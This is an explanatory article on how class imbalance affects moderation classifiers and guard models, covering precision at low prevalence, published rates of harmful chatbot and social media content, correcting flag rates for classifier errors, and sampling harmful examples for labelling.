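# Class imbalance in harmful-query data and how sampling shapes moderation classifiers

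## What a moderation classifier does and how it is scored

A moderation classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to break a content policy. Social platforms run these models on posts and comments. Chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies; a classifier used for this is called a guard model and is usually built from a language model. Developers train all of these classifiers on examples of harmful and safe text, but almost everything people write is harmless. A random sample of real messages therefore contains few harmful examples, and close to none for some kinds of harm. This large difference between the numbers of harmful and safe examples is called class imbalance.

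Developers make up for the shortage of harmful examples by searching traffic for them, writing them, or generating them with a language model. Each method changes what the classifier learns, and can also change what its scores mean and how well it appears to perform in a test.

### From prompt to decision

When a prompt reaches a moderated chatbot, the classifier scores it, typically from 0 to 1 and often for several categories of harm. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service with 13 categories. Its guide, *Moderation*, shows a frame from a war film scoring 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and close to zero for nearly everything else. Software then compares each score with a threshold and flags the input if the score is higher. In this example, the system flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence.

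The operator decides whether to allow flagged text, block it, or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes other responses, including adding instructions behind the scenes to steer the chatbot's answer, stopping the answer entirely in a narrow set of cases, and warning or closing accounts that show a pattern of violations. Some systems use two cut-offs instead of one. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial risk-control model that scores traffic an earlier model has already flagged. It escalates what it scores as clearly bad (about 10% of the flags), releases what it scores as clearly good, and leaves the rest to the existing process.

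A classifier learns to produce these scores from a labelled training set, in which each text is marked harmful (the positive class) or safe (the negative class). Training adjusts the model to give harmful texts high scores and safe texts low ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI built such a system, and OpenAI still refers developers who use its newer moderation model to that paper. The work starts with a policy that defines the categories. The next step is sampling, which means choosing which texts to label, since there are far too many to label them all. People label the chosen texts according to the policy, and developers then train the model on them, pick a threshold, and test the classifier on labelled texts kept out of training. The test texts also have to be sampled, so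 sampling affects both what the model learns and its measured performance.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages and 1,000 of them are harmful. The share of harmful texts in a stream, here 0.1%, is its prevalence. It always depends on a stated definition of harm. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the safe ones. Every message then falls into one of four cells:

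| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts the classifier flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

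Recall and the false positive rate each use only one row of the table, so neither would change if the stream held ten times as many harmful messages of the same sort. Precision uses a column, which includes both rows, so it depends on how many harmful and safe texts the stream contains. In the table, 92% of flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is 1%. People often misread that rate as the share of flags that are wrong.

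Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, defines the false positive rate, the row measure, exactly as above in its draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), where CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse. It is the one metric the draft names that every developer seeking accreditation must report, alongside "other appropriate performance metrics", but the draft sets no numerical ceiling for it. The government published the document of the same name in September 2026.

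Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly, is close to useless at low prevalence. The classifier in the table labels 900 harmful and 989,010 safe messages correctly, which makes it 99.0% accurate. A program that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate because it labels all 999,000 safe messages correctly, even though it misses every harmful one.

Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited their labellers. Agreement between labellers and auditors could look arbitrarily high on a random selection, because nearly every text was safe and both sides marked it so. For each category, they instead drew ten texts that the labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%, and computed the F1 score on those. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low. The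 classifier in the table has an F1 of 0.15.

### What the threshold trades

All of these numbers are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful texts but also flags more safe ones, while raising it reduces both counts. Average precision summarises performance across the whole range of thresholds. It is the mean of the precisions measured at each harmful text when the test texts are ranked from highest to lowest score. If the first, third and sixth of ten texts are harmful, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their average is 0.72. A classifier that ranked all three harmful texts at the top would score 1. Many papers, including that of Markov and colleagues, report the nearly identical area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Like precision, it depends on the prevalence of harmful texts in the test set.

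A classifier can rank messages well and still make poor decisions about them. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages about fraud, bullying and gambling harm. A software company funded the study. On the English gambling cases, the service's risk score separated harmful messages from harmless ones perfectly, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. The fault was in the rule that turned scores into decisions.

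The opposite fault, scores bunched at the extremes, is harder to repair. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. 99.8% of the model's scores were at zero or one, which leaves an operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a permitted false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A second guard that produced only a label had smoother scores that were also well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of texts scored 0.8 are harmful.

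### Precision depends on prevalence

The table generalises easily. Write p for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Out of N texts, pN are harmful and the classifier flags R of those; (1−p)N are safe and it flags F of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

precision = p·R / (p·R + (1−p)·F)

Here is the same classifier, with R at 90% and F at 1%, on a million messages from five different streams:

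| Prevalence | Harmful texts flagged | Safe texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 7% | 63,000 | 9,300 | 87% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of harmful and safe texts sees the results in the first row, while a moderator working through the queue may see those in the fourth. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled prompts, so 0.1% is not an extreme choice.

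Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of a flag being right equal the odds of harm before any test, p/(1−p), multiplied by R/F. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools that predict whether a defendant will commit violence, uses this to calculate that at a prevalence of 1% a classifier must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one for half its flags to be right. At 0.1% prevalence, it must be 999 times as likely. The ratio for the classifier in the table is 90. Perfect recall would raise that only to 100, and precision at 0.1% prevalence would rise from 8% to 9%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise precision to 15%. When harm is rare, nearly all the room to improve precision is in the false positive rate, and small differences in that rate can change precision a lot. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated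 images and calculates that at 1% prevalence one would have a precision of 57% and the other 13%, because the second has a false positive rate 9.4 times as high.

Screening twice can lower the false positive rate. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a check that takes very little compute screens all exchanges with the chatbot and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first check can have many false positives because a flag there leads to a second look, not a refusal. Under the formula, screening twice could also raise precision. If the first check performed like the classifier in the table, 8% of the texts reaching the second would be harmful, instead of 0.1%. A second classifier of the same quality would then bring precision to about 89%, but recall would fall to 81%. This assumes the two make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic,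 since a text that one model misclassifies has a fair chance of being misclassified by another. Over a month of real traffic, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. With recall at 90% and prevalence at 0.1%, a false positive rate that low would give a precision of 64%.

### How real systems compare

The worked example is roughly what a good commercial product achieves on a test set. Across the English cases, Tuzhykov measured a recall of 88.6% and a false positive rate of 1.3%, counting a message as flagged when the service recommended an action such as review or blocking. Precision ranged from 96% to 100% depending on the category, but the test sets were about half harmful. For social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up money or access), the measured rates imply that precision would fall from 95.7% on the test set to about 18% at a prevalence of 1%.

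Three of the six categories produced no false positives in English, but each had only a little over a hundred harmless cases, so the result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 3.2%. Combining that upper limit with the lower limit for recall, Tuzhykov could guarantee a precision of only about 20% at 1% prevalence in those categories. However, most of the harmless cases were deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, and the service flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages in the set. It may well do better than 1.3% on ordinary traffic, though nobody can tell from this test how much better.

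Other systems perform much worse than the example. Among guard models tested on the benchmark in *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 misses 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma misses 50.2%, largely because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. General-purpose language models tend instead to flag harmless items, with an average false positive rate of 33% on the same benchmark. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports results on randomly drawn posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. The model Gemma 3 flagged 28% of these posts with one style of examples in its instructions and 55% with another. At 55%, fewer than one in twenty of its flags would have been right even if it had caught every post the annotators flagged. Gemini 3.5 always flagged less than 6%, so the excess flagging is a problem with particular models rather than the approach.

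Users notice the false positive rate most, and they experience it per conversation. *FLAME* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false flag in a chat of t messages as 1 − (1−F)^t, where F is the per-message false positive rate and messages are treated as independent. For a 1% rate and five messages, this is 4.9%. In production, the developers found that the share of chats with a false flag was only about 1.8 times the per-message rate, less than the formula predicts. False positives also fall more heavily on people whose legitimate work resembles harmful activity. For example, Anthropic runs a verification programme for security professionals because its safeguards against cyberattacks can block tasks such as checking whether a software flaw is exploitable.

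### The rare-disease comparison

Doctors have long known this arithmetic from screening programmes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) explains how the company looks for conversations that show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI notes in a footnote that precision trades off against recall, so useful recall means tolerating some false positives. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The last row of the table above shows this case, with 90 sick people and 9,999 healthy people flagged. A test with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% to flag as many sick people as healthy ones.

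The comparison is fairly close, because OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A share that small is hard to estimate. Someone who ran the classifier from the table over a million messages and counted the flags would report about 10,000 cases when there were only 100. If the classifier's false positive rate then drifted from 1% to 1.1%, the count would rise by about 1,000, ten times the number of real cases, with no change in what users wrote.

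## How rare harmful requests are in real traffic, and why

A classifier's precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, and published rates for chatbots alone range from 0.01% to about a third. Differences in user behavior explain only part of that range. Researchers also count different units (messages, conversations or users), define harm more or less broadly, and often use another classifier to decide what is harmful.

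### Rates in chatbot traffic

The companies behind popular chatbots publish little about what people type into them, so most public figures come from free websites that academics set up. One of the first was a demo of Vicuna, an openly available chatbot. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a random sample of the opening messages people sent to the demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The researchers labelled the messages themselves, except those an automatic tool scored as very unlikely to be toxic, which they counted as safe. Of the 10,166 messages, 7.1% were toxic, including 1.75% that were jailbreaks, attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules.

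In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations that people had with 25 models on the Vicuna team's website from April to August 2023, along with the output of OpenAI's moderation model for every message. The model flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. The rate per user message is lower. One team measured 3.08% on a random 1,000 examples, while Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found 3.65% across all 1.5 million English user messages. With a sample of 1,000, the gap between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

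The 3.08% figure comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a second large collection. To build it, the team offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, from April 2023 through April 2024. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that the team could publish their chats. The team released about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of the user messages, and OpenAI's moderation model flagged 6.05%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both.

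*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had published at public links. Searching the Internet Archive for these links turned up 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2.9% of user messages, and Detoxify flagged 4.1%. The share flagged by OpenAI's model ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity, which people mostly use as a search engine, to 4.0% on Grok.

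Large commercial services have published few figures on how rare harmful requests are. OpenAI published some for ChatGPT in October 2025, but only on mental health, and warned that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

| Traffic | Collected | Rate | Unit | What counts | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (Lin and colleagues) | Mar–Apr 2023 | 7.1% | Opening messages | Toxic content, including jailbreaks | People, after an automatic filter |
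| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zhao and colleagues) | Apr–Aug 2023 | 3.08% | User messages | Any category in OpenAI's moderation model | That model |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | Apr–Aug 2023 | 5.4% | Conversations | One or more flagged messages | The same model |
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | 8.12%; 6.05%; 3.73% | User messages | Toxic content | Detoxify; OpenAI's model; both |
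| ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | 4.1%; 2.9% | User messages | Toxic content | Detoxify; OpenAI's model |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Published Oct 2025 | 0.05% | Messages | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent | OpenAI's internal measurement |
| ChatGPT | Published Oct 2025 | 0.15% | Weekly users | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | The same |
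| ChatGPT | Published Oct 2025 | 0.01% | Messages | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | The same |
| ChatGPT | Published Oct 2025 | 0.07% | Weekly users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | The same |

A rate can be several times higher when it counts users instead of messages. The share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, because one message in a week is enough to count a user. The gap also appears for ordinary topics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, healthcare accounts for a little over 5% of ChatGPT messages, but one user in four asks about it each week. The message rate applies to a classifier that scores single messages, and the user rate to a team that reviews accounts.

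A small share can also be a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million regular users at the time of the healthcare figures, so 0.15% of them is more than 1.2 million people a week.

### Rates on social media

The best public measurement of hate speech covers a single day. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, the team drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Three trained annotators labelled each sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label became the final one.

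Across the twelve samples, an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The rate was 0.2% for Kenya, 0.3% for Nigeria and for Indonesian, 1.0% for German and 1.7% for India. The average gives each sample equal weight, but people tweet far more in some languages than in others, so it does not estimate the rate for Twitter as a whole. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, so a definition of harm that included them would have given a much higher rate.

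The Kenyan figure also shows how much reading random sampling requires. Three people each read all 20,000 tweets and found only about 40 hateful ones. With so few, the true rate could still be anywhere from roughly 0.15% to 0.27% because of sampling error alone.

Meta and YouTube count views of harmful content, not posts. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, has reviewers check the videos, and reports the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. YouTube (2021) put this share at 0.16% to 0.18%, down by more than 70% since 2017. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as consistent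 in the first half of 2026.

| Platform | Date | Rate | Unit | What counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (Tonneau and colleagues) | 21 Sept 2022 | 0.7% on average; 0.2% to 1.7% | Original tweets | Hate speech | Three annotators per tweet |
| YouTube (YouTube) | Published Apr 2021 | 0.16–0.18% | Views | Any breach of the rules except spam | Reviewers, on a sample |
| Facebook (Engadget) | Jan–Mar 2025 | 0.09% | Views | Violent and graphic content | Reviewers, on a sample |

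A view-based rate depends on how quickly a platform removes violating content. YouTube said in 2021 that it removed 75% of the violating videos it detected before those videos had ten views. They hardly affect the view-based rate, but a classifier that checks uploads has to process them all. The share of uploads that violate the rules could therefore be far above 0.18%.

These rates can also change when the content on the platform does not. Meta attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for the people who label its samples in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). It gave much the same reason for most of a rise in nudity, violence and bullying in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Stricter gambling rules slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Meta announced in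 *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools will help measure prevalence in its next reports, which may cause another break in the series.

### Why safe messages dominate

Most people use chatbots for ordinary things. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises a study in which practical guidance (about 29%), looking for information (24%) and writing (about 24%) made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT activity. Tutoring alone was about 10%. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, based on OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations. Personal use includes recipes as well as crises, so this shift does not by itself imply more harm, but it is a reason to remeasure the prevalence of harmful requests periodically.

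**Narrow categories are rarer still.** A general figure such as 6% combines kinds of harm whose rates differ enormously. The table below shows what OpenAI's moderation model flagged in both of the large public chat collections. The last column is the number of randomly chosen WildChat messages that people would have to read to find 1,000 examples, if every flag were right and the model missed nothing.

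| Category | WildChat, share of messages | LMSYS-Chat-1M, share of conversations | Messages to read for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.93% | 3.40% | 17,000 |
| Violence | 0.79% | 0.95% | 127,000 |
| Harassment | 0.70% | 2.12% | 143,000 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 0.36% | 714,000 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.09% | 2,000,000 |

Nearly everything flagged on WildChat is sexual. Its self-harm rate is 0.05%, the same as OpenAI's 2025 figure for signs of suicidal thinking on ChatGPT and close to OpenAI's 2022 self-harm rate of 0.04%. The definitions differ, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the hundredfold gap between the highest and lowest rates in the chatbot table comes mostly from how broadly each team defined harm. An anonymous research site like WildChat and a mainstream product like ChatGPT may have similar self-harm rates even if their rates for sexual content are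 far apart.

**A few people may account for much of the harm, though the evidence is indirect.** In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat. Detoxify or OpenAI's model flagged at least one message in 17% of them. About 71% of the flagged conversations were requests for fiction, a category that includes role-play and erotica. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The researchers estimate that there were roughly 10,000 fiction users, so about 200 people produced over 150,000 conversations.

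A handful of heavy fiction users clearly shape the dataset. When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the total to 7.1%. These users are not necessarily heavy users of harmful fiction, since only 35% of fiction conversations were flagged, compared with about 7% of the rest. If those two rates held in the smaller sample, the overall flagged share would drop from 17% to about 9%. To exclude one prolific user, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) removed every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from a video game. It used the part of WildChat that had already passed a toxicity filter.

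Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one popular jailbreak prompt by only 211 users, about 18 each. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zeng and colleagues found 6,403 messages that matched their jailbreak patterns but only 2,199 distinct texts. A developer who collects harmful messages from such traffic therefore gets less variety than the count suggests. *Form Without Function* (2026) measured the concentration of harmful content more directly on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The ten accounts with the most harmful items, a tiny fraction of all accounts, posted 20.5% of the total. How far this applies to people is unknown.

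**Filters and bans remove harmful use, and refusals discourage it.** OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes looking for violations with classifiers, blocklists, human review and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones. OpenAI also closes accounts, and Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes bans on romance scammers and people running influence operations. Meta reported for the third quarter of 2025 that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, and that such mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content overall. Together, these figures imply that Meta removes less than 1% of everything people post.

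Refusals also reduce harmful requests, though less visibly. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that toxicity was often highest at the start of a conversation, because many users asked for toxic content, did not get it, and left. Zeng and colleagues likewise found flags on 4.03% of first messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3.25% of later ones. Refusals are probably only part of the reason, since some follow-ups, such as a request to continue, contain nothing that a classifier would flag even when they ask for more of the same.

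Meta's decision to relax its rules in early 2025 gives a rough idea of what happens when filtering weakens. Meta attributed the rise in violent content that quarter to more sharing and to its efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before the change and the six months after. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that violent threats rose sharply. Politics also changed over that year, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of moderation, but it does show that a specific kind of abuse can rise sharply while the platform's overall rate barely changes.

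### Where harmful content is common, and who is in the public datasets

Harmful content is not rare everywhere. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of the companion chatbot conversations it studied, which users had shared. Users usually introduced the harmful content. The percentage counts whole dialogues, and people tend to share striking ones, so the rate for all companion chats could be much lower.

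The highest rate comes from a later release of WildChat with data up to July 2025. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the publishers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations and 3.20 million remained, so about a third of the original total was toxic. This rate is hard to interpret because programs as well as people were using the service. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes large numbers of prompts built on identical templates for jobs such as translation. A filter for repeated openings cut the English part of the cleaned release from about a million conversations to 248,000. Anyone searching the cleaned release for harmful examples will not find the conversations that the publishers' tools flagged, because those were removed.

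Each public dataset comes from a site that attracts particular people. The Vicuna site was free, needed no registration, and invited visitors to compare models, which encourages them to test limits. WildChat's users found the service on Hugging Face or through links on Reddit. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, says that developers are over-represented and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on sites that require an account. Gupta and colleagues add that free access may have drawn people from countries where ChatGPT is banned. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 61.9% were creative or assisted writing, well over twice writing's share on ChatGPT. Most of the flagged content is in fiction, so that difference alone would raise WildChat's rate.

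Other biases make harmful requests look rarer than they are. WildChat's users knew that researchers would publish what they typed, which may have made a few of them more careful. ShareChat's users decided to share only after their conversations, so they had no such reason to be careful, but few people publish a conversation that embarrasses them. Yan and colleagues don't treat either dataset as representative of how people use chatbots, and they think ShareChat's lower toxicity reflects self-selection.

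Hostile users favor some models over others. On the Vicuna site, Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation model flagged something the user wrote in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B, counting duplicates. To check whether models provoke this, Zeng and colleagues measured harassment in users' first messages, before the model had replied. The rate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, compared with 0.34% to 2.26% after a reply. Models with little safety training attracted hostile users from the start. Forums with few rules probably also attract hostile users, because they take in people banned from stricter platforms.

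A developer therefore cannot assume that harmful requests are as common on one chatbot as on another, and old figures may not hold even for the same chatbot. The audit by Zeng and colleagues came out in September 2026 but covers conversations from 2023. The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 shared conversations that they update weekly, estimate that public chat datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months.

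### Why a flag rate is not a prevalence

Most of the chatbot rates above are flag rates, meaning the share of texts that a classifier flagged. A flag rate includes safe texts flagged by mistake and leaves out harmful texts the classifier missed. If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra corrects for both kinds of error.

Write f for the flag rate and, as before, p for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Correct flags make up p·R of all texts and false flags make up (1−p)·F, so

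f = p·R + (1−p)·F

Subtracting F from both sides gives f − F = p·(R − F), and therefore

p = (f − F) / (R − F)

Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.5% of traffic. The prevalence is (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.56%, a little over a third of the flag rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

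The estimate depends heavily on F, the false positive rate. Raising F from 0.8% to 1.2% lowers the estimated prevalence from 0.78% to 0.34%. Above 1.5% the formula gives a negative number, which means somebody measured F wrongly or on the wrong kind of text. Recall matters less here, since lowering it from 90% to 70% only raises the estimate to 0.72%. Developers need to measure F on ordinary traffic, because a test set full of deliberately difficult safe texts will usually make F too high and the corrected prevalence too low.

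For narrow categories, correcting the flagged rate for false positives may be impossible in practice. OpenAI's model flagged 0.05% of WildChat messages for self-harm. A false positive rate of 0.05% would produce that many flags in traffic with no self-harm, and distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.03% takes tens of thousands of labelled safe messages.

A classifier's flag rate can also be far lower than the true share of harmful messages. On the messages that Lin and colleagues labelled, OpenAI's 2023 model had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%. For every 100 toxic messages, it correctly flagged about 12 and wrongly flagged about 2 non-toxic ones. At those rates, it would flag about 1% of messages if 7.1% were toxic. This probably helps explain why people found 7.1% of messages toxic on the Vicuna site while OpenAI's model flagged only 3% to 4% there in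 the following months, although the definitions also differed. Zheng and colleagues warned that the model's recall might be low and that their data probably contained more harmful content than it flagged.

Comparing two classifiers' flags on WildChat gives some idea of what each one missed. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. OpenAI's model flagged 6.05% of messages and both tools flagged 3.73%, so Detoxify caught 62% of what OpenAI's model caught. If every flag was right and the tools missed messages independently, Detoxify would have caught about 62% of all toxic messages. Since it flagged 8.12% of messages, the true rate would be about 13%, higher than the 10.46% that at least one tool flagged. Any false flags would lower that estimate, and toxic messages that both tools tend to miss would raise it.

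### Estimating prevalence from a stratified sample

Labelling texts gives a more direct estimate, but at low prevalence a purely random sample wastes most of the work on safe texts. A stratified sample is cheaper. The developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, usually by classifier score, and people label a random sample from each. The developer then multiplies the harmful share in each stratum, h, by that stratum's share of all traffic, w, and adds up the results:

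p = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Suppose a classifier flags 15,000 of a million messages (1.5%), and people label 500 of the flagged messages and 500 of the 985,000 unflagged ones. They find 169 harmful messages in the flagged sample (33.8%) and none in the unflagged sample. Harmful messages make up 16.9% of the 1,000 labelled, but only because half of those came from the flagged group. Weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic gives an estimate for all messages of 0.015 × 33.8% + 0.985 × 0%, or 0.51%.

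One harmful message among the 500 unflagged ones would have raised the estimate to 0.70%, because each of those labels represents 1,970 messages, while each label in the flagged group represents 30. Finding zero out of 500 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6% in the unflagged group, which would put total prevalence at 1.1%. Most of the uncertainty is in this large group, where almost nothing is harmful, so extra labels help most there.

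Zeng and colleagues used this kind of weighting to estimate how often users mistreat the chatbot itself, by insulting or threatening it or pressing it to break its rules. They flagged messages using a list of hostile phrases and the harassment and hate categories of OpenAI's model. They then used a language model to judge samples of the flagged messages, and one of the researchers rechecked some of its judgments. The counts below follow from their published totals.

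| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| OpenAI's model only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total flagged | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The detectors flagged 3.00% of the 1,498,473 user messages, but only an estimated 0.90% actually mistreated the chatbot. Most of the messages that OpenAI's model alone flagged were requests for toxic text about somebody else, which is harmful under many policies but doesn't mistreat the chatbot.

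This estimate leaves out unflagged messages, so it treats them as containing no mistreatment. The researchers checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, this time including OpenAI's other categories, and found four missed cases of hostile or harmful use in the broad sense. If those 29 were typical of all unflagged messages, missed cases would make up about 13% of the traffic, several times the share that the detectors flagged. A sample of 29 is far too small to support that figure, and the margin of error for the rate within the sample runs from 5.5% to 30.6%, but the check shows how much an estimate can depend on messages that hardly anyone has labelled.

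Lin and colleagues also assumed that messages with very low automatic scores were safe, which covered 4,668 of their first 7,599. They had a better reason to, because they had first labelled 720 messages in full and found that the cut-off would have missed one of the 48 toxic ones. Correcting for misses at that rate raises their toxic share from 7.1% to about 7.3%. Even a miss rate of about 11%, the highest compatible with that result, would raise it only to 8%.

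## Searching traffic for harmful examples to label

Collecting k harmful examples by random sampling takes about k/p labels, where p is their prevalence. Markov and colleagues found threatening hate, meaning hateful text that threatens or calls for violence, in 0.03% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic. At that rate, 100 examples take about 333,000 labels. The team also tried active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help decide which texts people label next. Threatening hate then made up 0.67% of the labelled texts, so 100 examples take about 15,000 labels.

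A small random sample can also miss a rare category entirely. If 0.03% of texts contain threatening hate, a sample of 2,000 will contain 0.6 examples on average and has a 55% chance of containing none.

Cheaper methods use a signal, such as a keyword or a score, to choose which texts people read. Nobody reads the harmful texts that the signal misses, and a developer who looks only at the labelled data can't see what is missing.

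### Discarding texts that look safe

The most cautious approach is to label everything except what a tool scores as clearly safe. Lin and colleagues did this for ToxicChat. To choose the cut-off, they compared the labels from their 720-message trial with the scores of two moderation services. They grouped the messages by score and calculated how many they could skip with at most 1% error in each group. They could have skipped 40% of the messages using OpenAI's service and 61% using Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. They chose Perspective and skipped everything it scored below about 0.04. This cut the labelling in their first batch by about 60% and missed an estimated one in 48 toxic messages.

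Perspective was almost useless as a classifier on the same kind of data, catching only 2.7% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat's test set at its recommended threshold of 0.7. But nearly all the toxic messages scored above 0.04, so a cutoff there could still separate out a large group of safe messages.

Skipping 61% of texts, however, makes harmful ones at most 2.6 times as common in what remains. That helps when 7% of messages are toxic, but at 0.03%, finding 100 examples would still take about 130,000 labels. The 48 toxic messages in the trial are also too few to show whether the misses are concentrated in one kind of harm. They may be concentrated in jailbreaks, because many contain no offensive words. Perspective caught 1.2% of jailbreaks at its recommended threshold.

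### Keywords

Searching for words associated with harm raises the yield far more. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes unusually fully how such a search works and what it misses. The project has the same lead researcher as HateDay but covers only Nigeria. The team collected 2.2 billion tweets from users whose profiles gave a location there, and set aside a random 100 million to search for training examples.

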